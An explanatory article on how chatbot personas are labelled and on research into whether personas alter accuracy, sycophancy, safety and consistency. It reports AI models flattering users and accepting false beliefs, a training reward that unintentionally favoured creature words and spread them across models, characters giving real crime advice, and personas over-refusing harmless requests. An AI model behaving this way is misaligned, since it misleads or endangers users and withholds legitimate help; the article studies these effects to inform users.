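# How Selectable Chatbot Personas Should Be Labelled So Users Can Predict Their Behavior

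## Selectable personas and what their menus tell users

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on large language models, which learn to continue text by training on large amounts of it. The same model can write like a lawyer, a pirate or a bored teenager, so providers offer menus of personas. A persona is a named personality or character that users can select to change how the chatbot responds. A user who selects none gets the default.

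Before choosing a persona, the user typically sees a name and a line of description, sometimes with a warning or an age limit. Together, these make up the persona's label. The persona has not replied yet, so the user has to rely mostly on the label.

Selectable personas include style presets, characters and companions. A style preset is a manner of speaking that the provider offers. "Efficient" in OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, is the same assistant using fewer words. A character has its own identity, fictional or modelled on a real person, and either the provider or a user may have made it. On Character.AI, where people build and share chatbots, users can talk to Dumbledore or an imitation of Elon Musk. A companion is a character designed for a continuing social or romantic relationship with the user. Replika, for example, gives each customer one companion to shape. In practice, it can be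 hard to tell companions from other characters. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) examined 1,468 of the most popular characters on Character.AI and found that 63% came with text that set up an intimate relationship, such as with a boyfriend, a wife or a secret crush. But they interpreted many users as wanting to act out a scene rather than have a lasting relationship.

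A developer can make a persona in roughly three ways. The one that takes the least work is a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. OpenAI publishes sample prompts for developers who want something like ChatGPT's presets in their own products. The "Efficient" sample forbids opinions, emotional language, emojis, greetings and closing remarks, and the "Professional" sample specifies a relationship that is "cordial but transactional". The second way is extra training. The developer shows the model many examples of the wanted manner and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that the manner persists without any instruction. The third way is to adjust the model's internal activity while it runs. To make a persona sarcastic, for example, the developer records that activity during sarcastic replies and during neutral ones,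 takes the difference, and adds some multiple of it whenever the model writes. Developers can combine these methods. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) adds the original training text and the design of the screen to the list of things that shape a persona, none of which users can see from a menu.

### The ChatGPT menu

ChatGPT has one of the fuller labels on the market. Besides the default, which OpenAI describes as clear and neutral, users can pick from six presets. (There was a seventh, "Nerdy", when TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* went through the menu in December 2025; OpenAI has since retired it.) Each preset has a short description and two lists, headed "What to expect" and "Best for", which come to this:

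| Preset | What to expect | Best for |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | Formal, precise phrasing; clear structure; the jargon of the user's field; workplace forms of address in languages that have them | Workplace communication and documentation |
| Friendly | Trade-offs and likely outcomes; an occasional clarifying question; help in reaching one's own decision | Talking through decisions, reflection, planning |
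| Candid | Straight answers; risks and gaps pointed out, with suggestions; encouragement; little small talk | Gut checks on plans and drafts; feeling stuck |
| Quirky | Jokes and odd observations; metaphors, stories, thought experiments; real answers inside the playful framing | Brainstorming, creative writing, "what if" questions |
| Efficient | The answer first, then brief reasoning or steps; problems split into inputs, levers and outputs; occasional citations | Technical tasks, checklists, troubleshooting |
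| Cynical | Candid replies that may include sarcasm; irreverence without hostility | Entertaining but usable advice; brainstorming with an edge |

Some of these entries are specific enough to check. For example, anyone can count how many of Efficient's replies begin with the answer. Other entries are closer to advertising, such as the Quirky entry about surprises that make serious topics feel lighter.

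OpenAI also prints sample replies from every preset to the same nine prompts. These are probably the most useful part of the label, because they correct the impressions the names give. In one prompt, a user whose message was read an hour ago without a reply wonders whether they are overthinking the silence. The Efficient preset answers: "You are assuming intent from silence." The Cynical preset jokes about plot twists, then reassures the user that the silence is no verdict on their worth. Someone who saw only the names would surely have expected the colder reply from Cynical.

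One sample also fits poorly with its preset's description. Professional is the formal and precise preset, but its reply to a question about whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket includes a warning not to expect "a furry little Serena Williams". A user who trusted the description would not have expected that joke. OpenAI picked these replies, and many are only opening lines, so they illustrate the presets but don't measure how they behave.

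The most consequential statement on the page is OpenAI's claim that changing the personality affects only how ChatGPT communicates, not what it can do or which safety rules it follows. But OpenAI's own lists also cover content, such as whether a reply mentions risks, trade-offs or sources. A user who shows Candid a business plan is hoping for objections that another preset might leave out. In its guide for developers, OpenAI calls personality an "operational lever" that should not be treated as "aesthetic polish" and says it steers decision-making style, though it also advises developers to confine personality to how the model responds. The claim that only communication changes is therefore a factual claim about the model's behavior that could be false, and users can't check it from the menu.

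The preset does not govern everything ChatGPT writes. A user who has selected Friendly and asks for Python code gets ordinary code, and emails or résumés follow the request and the context. Saved memories (facts and preferences that ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations) and custom instructions work alongside the preset. A conflicting memory, such as a preference for serious replies, may override the preset or weaken its visible traits, and instructions during a conversation can also obscure it. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these limits, but they mean that two people who read the same entry and pick the same preset may get noticeably different chatbots, and neither can tell from the label which one they will get.

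Further controls widen the gap. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes four, for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Users can turn each one up, turn it down or leave it alone. That makes 81 combinations for each base style and 567 across the default and the six presets, but OpenAI describes only seven of them. The TechRadar reporter spent a weekend with these controls and found that they did what their names suggested, which is encouraging but only one person's impression. The characteristics page also includes an unusually good label for the warmth control. It says that turning warmth down makes the tone more neutral without changing the length or completeness of replies. This is a behavioral disclosure, a statement that describes what a setting does specifically enough for someone to test it, in this case partly by counting words.

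### The Alexa+ menu

Alexa+, the current version of Amazon's voice assistant, has four styles. Amazon presents Brief as short and direct, Chill as a laid-back friend, Sweet as the user's "biggest cheerleader" and Sassy as sarcastic, with "occasional censored profanity". All four are supposed to change the tone but not the capabilities. Begeek's *Amazon donne enfin un nouveau ton à Alexa* (2026) goes further, telling French readers that the styles do not affect the accuracy of answers either. Amazon comes close to this in its announcement by describing the same answer in a different delivery, but it does not explicitly mention accuracy.

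Amazon says each of its four styles combines positions on five scales: wordiness, enthusiasm, formality, bluntness, and humor, which ranges from quiet wit to open sarcasm. These positions could have made an excellent label, since customers could compare the styles scale by scale. But Amazon gives only loose positions for Brief (concise, casual, direct, little humor) and Sweet (warm, expressive, casual, encouraging), and none for the other two. Customers instead get a recording of each style answering "How's it going?" GeekWire heard "All systems operational" from Brief and "all systems are in harmony" from Chill. The recordings convey each style's tone, but they are much less help in predicting how Sassy, for example, will respond to bad news.

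Sassy is also the only one of the four with a warning and restrictions. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Alexa+ gets a new adults-only “Sassy” mode*, the Alexa app warns of explicit language and "mature subject matter" when a user switches the style on. The user must also pass an additional security check, which can be a Face ID scan on an iPhone. The style is unavailable while Amazon Kids, the company's service for children, is enabled.

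Sassy's label includes both "explicit language" and "occasional censored profanity". Engadget's *Alexa+ can now swear, thanks to a new personality style* describes a reporter's attempt to make Sassy swear, which produced nothing stronger than "damn" and "hell". One short trial cannot establish what the style does over months, but the result fits the second phrase better than the first. Amazon's word "unfiltered" is even less accurate, because Sassy still refuses explicit sexual content, hate speech, illegal activity, self-harm content and targeted personal attacks, according to ConsumerAffairs.

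The security check is also easy to misread. Face ID matches a face to the one enrolled on the phone and does not estimate age, so it can confirm that the phone's owner is switching Sassy on, but not that the owner is an adult. The Shortcut's *Amazon has added a 'sassy' personality to Alexa+* presumes that the scan is there to make sure the user is an adult. Amazon describes the check as a condition of activation, and each style is set for a device rather than a person. As far as one can tell from Amazon's description, a guest or visiting child who talks to the kitchen speaker the next day would not encounter the scan or the warning.

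### What a user-made character discloses

Large companies wrote both of those labels to describe a handful of settings. Character.AI, by contrast, had about 18 million characters by 2025, nearly all written by amateurs. When Kieserman and colleagues documented the site's character creation form that year, creators had to provide only a name (up to 20 characters) and a greeting, which is the character's first message. They could also add a tagline (up to 50 characters), a description (up to 500), up to five category tags, and a definition (up to 32,000) covering the character's backstory and how it should talk and act. Creators could keep the definition private.

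The private text matters because the model receives it. To test this, Kieserman and colleagues built 40 copies of one character, each with its age written in only one field (the tagline, description, greeting or definition). When asked their age, 39 copies answered correctly and one declined to answer. A user may therefore read a name, a tagline and a description totalling at most 570 characters, while the model works from a text more than fifty times as long that the user cannot open.

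Publishing the definition would help, but less than one might hope. The same researchers built 50 more copies with conflicting ages in different fields, such as 21 in one and 61 in another, and found no consistent rule for which field the chatbot followed. As the number of contradictions rose, the chatbot became more likely to state an age that appeared in none of the fields. Kieserman and colleagues treat the creator's text only as evidence of what the creator wanted.

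Characters sometimes behave differently from what users expect. One Reddit user who wanted a slow romance complained that the character proposed marriage after a single compliment. Others found characters flirting in the middle of family stories. Some creators know they can't fully control their bots and warn that a new one may behave unexpectedly. If the warning is in the greeting, users see it only after opening the chat.

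### What each part of a label can do

These menus have a few components in common, including names and descriptions. A name is quick to read and draws on what the reader already knows about sassy people or about Dumbledore. But it doesn't show how strong the trait will be, and the reader may pick the wrong meaning. A cynical person distrusts other people's motives, for example, whereas OpenAI's Cynical is mostly sarcastic. A description can make the meaning clear and state limits, as OpenAI does for code and emails. But its writer usually wants people to choose the persona and may never have checked how it behaves.

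A content descriptor is a short phrase naming a kind of content, such as "explicit language". Readers learn from it that this content can appear, but not how often, how strong it is or what triggers it. An age rating combines all concerns into one number, the minimum age that someone recommends or permits. A parent can act on that number quickly, but can't tell from it whether the concern was swearing, sex or emotional dependence.

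A gate is a check that users must pass before they can use a persona. It belongs with the label, even though it doesn't describe the persona, because users draw conclusions from it. Someone who has to scan their face to hear Sassy will reasonably infer that the content is strong, but judging by Engadget's trial, it is milder than they would expect.

### True and informative

A label works if people who have read it predict the persona's behavior better than people who have not. To test this, researchers could show two groups the same new prompts, each with several candidate replies, and ask them to pick the one the persona gave. Only the first group would have read the label. If that group picked correctly 70% of the time and the other group 50% (invented figures), the label would have improved accuracy by 20 percentage points. If both groups scored the same, the label would not have helped.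 A label can also make predictions worse. People who know only that Professional is formal will probably do worse on the raccoon question than people who know nothing and guess.

A label can fail this test by being inaccurate or by being uninformative, meaning that it is true but does not narrow down what to expect. The warnings from those Character.AI creators are uninformative. "May produce unexpected content" is true of practically every persona on a language model, including both Efficient and a mafia boss, so it doesn't help a reader predict how a particular persona will behave.

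A user might think a persona is equally likely to swear often, rarely or never. The label "May produce unexpected content" doesn't help the user narrow this down. "May contain strong language" makes "never" unlikely but does little to help the user choose between "often" and "rarely". If accurate, "Swears in about one reply in fifty, always bleeped" means the persona swears rarely. It is also the only one of the three labels that a tester could easily show to be false. A provider that worries only about making false statements is safest using the vaguest label, so requiring accuracy alone will tend to make labels less useful for predicting behavior.

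## Whether a persona changes more than tone

OpenAI says a preset only guides how ChatGPT communicates. One way to test this is to switch the persona on and off and compare how often the chatbot gives wrong answers, agrees with the user or refuses a request. Researchers have mostly done this with other models, whose training they control, but OpenAI has also published a detailed case from ChatGPT.

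### The Nerdy preset

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI staff began checking its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to check for those words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" was 175% more common than before the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common, but the increases didn't cause much concern.

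GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time the staff found that mentions of the creatures clustered in conversations with users who had selected Nerdy. That preset produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others.

Nerdy's system prompt accounts for some of this. It instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", to promote science and critical thinking, and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". But OpenAI had also trained its models to perform the personality using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, a scoring system called a reward grades them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Staff compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to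 the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward for Nerdy tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI had not intended this. Presumably goblin metaphors scored well because they were graded as playful.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the habit should have stayed there. It didn't. As creature words became more common with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI's explanation is a loop: the reward favors playful answers, some of those contain goblins, the company reuses some of the model's answers as examples in later training, and the next model produces goblins more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples turned up many goblins and gremlins, and the wider investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of tics. (Most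 of the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy preset, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. OpenAI had to instruct Codex, its coding agent, not to mention them.

The audit is good evidence that the reward favored goblins. The account of how the goblins spread is plausible but less certain, since OpenAI did not report training a model without the reward to see whether they went away.

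Disclosing how a company made a persona is a poor substitute for checking what the persona writes. If OpenAI had printed the Nerdy prompt on its menu, a careful reader would have expected jokes and enthusiasm for science but not goblins, since the excerpt OpenAI later published doesn't mention creatures. Publishing the reward would have helped little more, because OpenAI itself didn't know what the reward favored until it compared answers.

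Training one persona can also make another persona's label wrong. Someone who had never opened the Nerdy preset could still get more mentions of goblins because of it. OpenAI could have described Professional accurately, left that preset alone, and still had an outdated description one model later. The sample reply for Friendly on OpenAI's menu includes the phrase "fuzzy chaos gremlin", which may be an example, though a single word can't be traced to its cause. Goblins are harmless, but the same loop could spread harmful habits. If a reward for friendliness happened to favor answers that agree with the user, the other presets might become more agreeable too.

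### Warmth and errors

Warmth is a more serious test, because users may rely on a warm chatbot when they are upset. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in about 1,600 real ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, making each reply warmer. They then trained five models on the results, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o. The rewriting was meant to change only the tone. The instructions, published in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), include requirements to add empathy, reassurance and informality, and to "preserve all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content".

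The warm models then answered questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were an average of 7.4 percentage points higher, with the largest increase on medical questions (8.6 points) and the smallest on trivia (4.9).

The researchers also added a sentence to each question in which the user mentioned a feeling, a relationship with the chatbot or what was at stake. In another version the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Accepting such a belief is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The gap between the warm and original models depended on what the user had added:

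| What the user's message contained | Extra wrong answers from the warm models, per 100 questions |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the chatbot, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract puts the increase at 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages. The averages are probably the better guide to what a typical user would see. The Oxford Internet Institute's web summary of the work, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), illustrates the errors with the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

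To test whether any retraining could have done this damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap in error rates from 7.4 points to 7.0. So the cause seems to be warmth itself, or at least something that came with it in the rewritten replies.

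The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest one, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. OpenAI's assurances about abilities and safety rules would therefore have been roughly true of these models, but the conclusion that only communication changes would have been false. A provider could run the standard tests, find nothing wrong and publish that conclusion in good faith. The same applies to ChatGPT's separate warmth control, which OpenAI groups with settings that let users "keep the same capabilities". A model can keep the ability to answer a medical question correctly and still do so less often when the user sounds sad.

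It is unclear how much of this applies to ChatGPT's presets. The researchers tested models from 2024 and used a fairly simple training method. Companies may use better methods, and people may rarely send messages that combine sadness, a wrong belief and a factual question. The effects were also smaller and less consistent when the researchers used a system prompt instead of training to make the models warmer, although two models still lost up to 12 and 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs.

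That last result is reassuring only for presets that are just prompts, and the Nerdy case shows that OpenAI trained its models for at least one of ChatGPT's presets. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the company has also had to reverse an update to GPT-4o's personality because of sycophancy. A warm preset on a current model may well lose less accuracy than their warm models did. But showing that it loses none would take a test, and OpenAI's menu doesn't list error or agreement rates for any preset.

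### Agreeable characters

One would expect a chatbot with an agreeable persona to be more sycophantic. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested this on 13 small open models in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*. They wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, each described in roughly 50 to 100 words in the system prompt. To score a persona's agreeableness, they had the model fill in a 40-item personality questionnaire about the character. Then the model, in character, answered 4,950 prompts in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement. An answer scored 1 for agreeing, 0.5 for partly agreeing and 0 for disagreeing.

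In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more. The correlation was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.868, which means the agreeableness score accounts for about three quarters of the variation in sycophancy between that model's personas. If a label gave this score, users could predict fairly well which of two personas is more likely to agree with them.

An "agreeable" label would also mislead anyone who compared the character with the default. Llama 3.1 8B's average sycophancy score was 0.36 without a persona and 0.05 with one, and by the researchers' measure 99.3% of its personas were clearly less sycophantic than the default. All nine models with the positive link had lower averages with personas than without. Outside that group, Gemma 3 1B's average rose from 0.37 to 0.59 with personas. On Llama, "more agreeable than most characters" could be a true label for a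 kindly mediator, while "more agreeable than the default" would almost certainly be false. If the label is just "agreeable", the user has to guess which comparison is meant.

This seems to conflict with the warmth results, where the warm models did worse than the originals. But a character with a job, a history and opinions may have more reasons to disagree with the user than a generic assistant does. Shah and colleagues suggest something similar, that a persona anchors the model, although they didn't test this. The questions also differed. Ibrahim and colleagues used questions with correct answers, whereas many of these prompts were about ethics, politics or personal choices, where agreeing with the user isn't necessarily a mistake.

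This result should be read cautiously. A program classified the answers partly by matching keywords, so it might miss agreement that a character expresses in an unusual way. The models were also all small, and in the largest, GPT-OSS 20B, the pattern reversed, and more agreeable personas agreed somewhat less. A provider that wants to use agreeableness as a warning sign would first have to check that the link holds in its own model.

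### How much people use the chatbot

A persona can also change what the user does. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a December 2025 experiment on Agnes AI, a chatbot platform based in Singapore. They randomly assigned 9,586 newly registered users to one of two personas for 18 days. The relational persona was warm, empathetic and engaging, while the non-relational one was concise, neutral and focused on the task. Both used the same model and differed only in the system prompt.

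Users with the relational persona exchanged 24.2% more rounds of messages and started 8.1% more sessions. They also had the chatbot make 12.3% more files, such as images and reports, so the extra conversation wasn't all small talk. Users didn't choose their persona, so this is good evidence that the persona caused the difference. One author works for the company behind the platform, but the main finding, that a prompt can keep people talking, is not especially flattering for a company to publish.

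The effect depended on why people used the chatbot. Among users whose first message asked for a concrete task, the researchers found no significant effect in the first session. Users who opened by socializing exchanged 16.0% more rounds but did not get significantly more files. The number of later sessions that began with socializing rose by 49.4%, but from a small base, and the share of users who came back to socialize at all rose by only 1.2 percentage points.

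Some of those users may have enjoyed themselves more. Others would probably want to know beforehand that a persona tends to lead to longer conversations, especially when they are choosing a companion, and the label "Warm and engaging" doesn't include that information. However, the experiment isn't enough to write that part of the label for an actual menu, because it had no group using an ordinary default. The relational persona may have increased use, the terse one may have reduced it, or both.

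### Safety on character platforms

On platforms where users make the characters, safety varies a good deal between characters. Wei, Zhang and Tyson tested 16 of these platforms, including Character.AI, in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security symposium. They used 5,000 questions designed to draw out unsafe answers on subjects such as fraud, illegal activities and misinformation. On each platform, they divided the questions among 100 popular characters and then again among 100 others. A separate language model judged which answers were unsafe.

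On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. Even the best platform gave unsafe answers to about 39%. The personas may not account for the whole difference, because many of these platforms use models that they have adapted for less restricted conversation. A blank character on the same platform might also have given many unsafe answers.

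Comparing characters within a platform is more informative because it removes most of the difference between models. On every platform, the rate of unsafe answers varied between characters more than chance would explain. Villains and members of criminal groups had rates more than 15 points above their platform's average. Rates were about 13 points above average for cruel, vain or corrupt characters and about 10 points below for humble, optimistic or diplomatic ones. Creators choose these traits together, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of changing a single word in a description.

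A user who picks a villain expects insults and threats, and the researchers accept that fiction needs bad characters, but some villains also gave advice on real crimes. On all nine platforms that flagged characters as adult, those characters gave more unsafe answers than the others, significantly so on five, even though the researchers didn't count sexual content against them. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content failed on 46% of the questions about it. The flag was therefore a poor guide to behavior, since it didn't cover the other risks of adult characters and users couldn't rely on unflagged characters to avoid adult content.

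Wei and colleagues also tried to predict which characters were less safe from each character's traits, popularity and adult flag. Their best classifier scored 0.81, where 1 means catching every less safe character without any false alarms. That score is promising, but they left out the characters in the middle, which are the hardest to classify. For particular kinds of harm, the best scores ranged from 0.56 for defamation to 0.75 for security threats. The researchers would like platforms to warn users about specific categories of harm, but with scores like these, many of those warnings would be wrong.

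### Effects too small to matter

Providers are right that many changes of persona do little harm. Mentioning a goblin in a metaphor, for example, does not hurt the user. Results from the cold models suggest that a terse preset like Efficient can be as accurate as the default. A relational persona may not much affect people who use a chatbot to get a task done, at least at first. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, a character's race had a negligible effect on safety, and male and female characters scored about the same.

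Some evidence from inside the models also suggests that style is partly separate from knowledge. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. In each of two small models, three heads accounted for much of a persona's style and had little effect on factual content. Adjusting only those heads produced the wanted trait with less damage to the text than the usual method, which adjusts the model's activity more broadly. A provider using this technique might come closer to changing only the tone.

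The six traits Izawa and colleagues studied included sycophancy and malice as well as humor, and largely the same attention heads contributed to all of them. These heads therefore control more than what most people mean by tone. When Izawa and colleagues used the usual method at high strength, the text became incoherent, but scores on a standard knowledge test moved by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits. A provider therefore can't conclude from a steady score on that test that a persona's side effects are small.

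Whether an effect is too small to mention depends on who will use the persona. Five more wrong answers per hundred trivia questions might not bother someone who wants a cheerful quiz partner. But twelve more wrong answers per hundred when the user is sad is a lot for a companion that people confide in, and an average over all users would hide that increase.

### Forecasting side effects

It would help if providers could predict side effects before release. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that the spread of a trained habit from one subject to another is fairly predictable. They trained five open models to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic in one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the same habit appeared in another, such as home repairs. They use "persona" to mean a habit like these, not a menu option.

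The two rates follow a line once each is converted with the inverse of the normal distribution, written Φ⁻¹. This turns a rate of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1, and 16% into about −1. The relationship is then:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

Here α sets the height of the line and β sets its slope. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6 (invented figures), a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 31% of home-repair questions. If its medical rate rose to 84%, its home-repair rate would rise to about 54%.

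Each pair of subjects has its own line, which is mostly the same across models. A line fitted on four models could therefore predict the fifth, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 1 would be perfect. Sycophancy also spread almost completely to other subjects. Models trained to flatter users in legal answers did so about as often on finance, security and sports. If menu presets behave the same way, a label that described a preset as sycophantic in only one subject would probably be false.

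Training only the last few layers of a model reduced the spread of unsafe advice but made little difference for sycophancy. Some forecasts would also have failed. For one pair of subjects, a model called OLMo had a slope of only 0.16, while the other models ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, so a forecast based on them would have overstated how quickly the habit spread in OLMo.

Mukherjee and colleagues used five small models and trained faults into them on purpose, which is not how a provider makes a preset. The method also works only after someone has named a habit and measured it in at least one subject. OpenAI could perhaps have used it to predict how common mentions of goblins would become outside Nerdy, once staff had started counting them. It can't predict that rewarding playfulness will produce them in the first place, or that training for warmth will lead to wrong medical answers.

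## Whether a persona stays the same over time

Persona drift is a change in a persona's behavior over a conversation or between versions of a model, so a persona that matches its label at first may later surprise users. It happens mainly when the conversation gets longer, the user adds instructions or memories, or the provider edits the persona or replaces the underlying model. Providers can foresee some of these causes much better than others, which limits what a label can tell users about them.

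### Long conversations

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, followed eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, the vampire Lestat and Michael Scott from *The Office*, through conversations of more than 100 rounds, each made up of one user message and one reply. Seven models played each character from a system prompt, and the same models without a character served as the default. In half the conversations, the user interviewed the character, asking about its childhood or its favorite book. In the other half, the user sent requests taken from real chatbot users, such as one for a shortbread recipe or one for a four-day itinerary in Lyon.

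The researchers tested how a character answered hundreds of questions at different points in a conversation. Holding a new 50-round conversation before every question would have been far too expensive, so they generated each long conversation in advance and cut it off at ten evenly spaced points. With *t* rounds and *n* cuts, cut number *i* (counting from 0) comes after round *i* × *t* / (*n* − 1), rounded down. For 102 rounds and ten cuts, the cuts come after rounds 0, 11, 22, 34 and so on up to 102. The researchers then placed each of these beginnings, called dialogue prefixes, before every test question, and the model answered as if the question were the user's next message. Only the prefix changed, so any difference in the answers must come from it.

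A language model acting as a judge rated how well each character kept to its background, style and role. In the task conversations, scores were significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they were significantly lower only in the last rounds. The characters became more like the default, using fewer words such as Gaston's "magnificent" and more phrases such as "as an AI". By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished characters from the default had fallen by 41%.

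Every conversation fitted within the model's limit, so the character's description was still in the model's input. The usual explanation for drift, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarizes, is that a growing conversation outweighs the system prompt. The model's own earlier replies probably matter too. In a small experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. After the experimenters altered the model's stored internal record of its past replies, without changing the words, it called itself a "language model" ten times out of ten. The influence of earlier replies could explain why the interviews preserved the characters better, since an answer about Lestat's childhood gives the model more text in his character to continue from than a shortbread recipe does.

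Stories seem to have a similar effect to interviews. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models played characters through whole simulated stories. Their average scores for the character's knowledge, relationships and traits stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100, with no decline in the typical run. Drift over a conversation may therefore be a bigger problem for a style preset used for work than for a character in a role-play app.

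Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested whether the characters refused harmful requests, and whether they refused harmless ones that merely sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a Python script. The results depended on the conversation as well as its length:

| | At the start, compared with the default | After a long interview | After many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | Less often | More often than at the start, reaching or passing the default's rate | More often than at the start, but less than after an interview |
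| Refuses harmless requests | More often | More often still | Less often than at the start |
| Quality of general answers | Worse | Catches up with the default | Rises, then falls, as the default's also does |

For example, one model playing Lestat began to answer a question about how to kill someone painfully, but refused to answer the same question after 102 rounds of interview. The same model playing the witch Mary Sibley first helped a user stage a massacre for a TV show, but later refused to help, "even for a fictional TV show".

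The refusal results are the most reliable, because the judge model agreed with a human rater on 98% of refusals. They agreed on only 58% of ratings for the quality of general answers, so the last row of the table is much less reliable. The conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot use, so few people would reach the final rounds, though many more would reach round 7. Personas faded less in larger models, but even Gemini 2.5 Flash showed significant gaps, and newer models may do better. All of the personas came from system prompts, so a persona trained into the model by its provider might last longer.

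A provider can check for this drift before release by running the same test on its own personas. The label could then report the result, for example "stays in character during role play, but sounds more like the default after about ten work questions" (an invented result). Giving a single number of rounds for all conversations would be misleading, because drift depends so much on the type of conversation.

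### A default that also drifts

Telling users that a persona "fades toward the default" is useful only if the default itself stays the same. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) copied a real coding session with 1,242 user turns at 12 points and put unrelated questions to the copies. It compared the answers with those the same model gave after meaningless filler of the same length. Of 23 models, 17 lost at least 0.30 points on a 3-point scale of how much they sounded like the usual assistant. For example, one model denied having a favorite programming language after the filler but chose Python after the coding session. The change often appeared by the first point measured instead of building up gradually.

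In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), three open models stayed close to their usual assistant behavior while coding and writing in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. These results don't necessarily contradict the evidence above, because the study measured the models' internal activity, and its coding conversations were short chats compared with a session of over a thousand turns with tools. The user's latest message also explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was. The topic of a conversation can evidently matter as much as its length, and people are likely to bring emotional problems to a companion.

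Some of this drift is easy to repair. Ding and colleagues inserted one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and demonstrated the kind of answer they wanted. This restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured, though their control exchanges suggest that the interruption itself may account for part of the effect. A provider could try the same with a persona by repeating its description every few rounds, and might then have less drift to disclose.

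### Instructions, memories and described events

Users change personas deliberately, by asking for shorter answers or saving a preference for serious answers. They may also change them indirectly, by telling a character that something has happened to it. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a personality questionnaire before and after placing them in 12 situations: six locations, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as marriage or losing a job. The questionnaire scores five traits, each out of 60.

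In one test, the researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini to play a person low in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and become upset. It scored 13.53. When the prompt added that the person was going through a divorce, the score rose to 19.70. The same addition lowered the score of a high-neuroticism persona from 55.13 to 52.48. The gap between the two personas shrank from about 42 points to 33, but a user who picked the calm one would still get the calmer of the two.

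This probably overstates the effect of an ordinary mention of divorce. The prompt told the model to immerse itself in the situation and that the event "might subtly influence" its reactions, which encourages a change. A score of 13.53 is also almost the lowest possible, so it could hardly have fallen. And the paper gives another result from the same test opposite signs in its text and tables, so its smaller effects need checking.

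The software around the model made a larger difference than most of the situations did. In several locations, GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score fell by about 2 points when the model ran on its own, but by nearly 20 when it ran inside AutoGen, a framework for building agents. A persona label that is accurate in one app might therefore be wrong in another that uses the same model.

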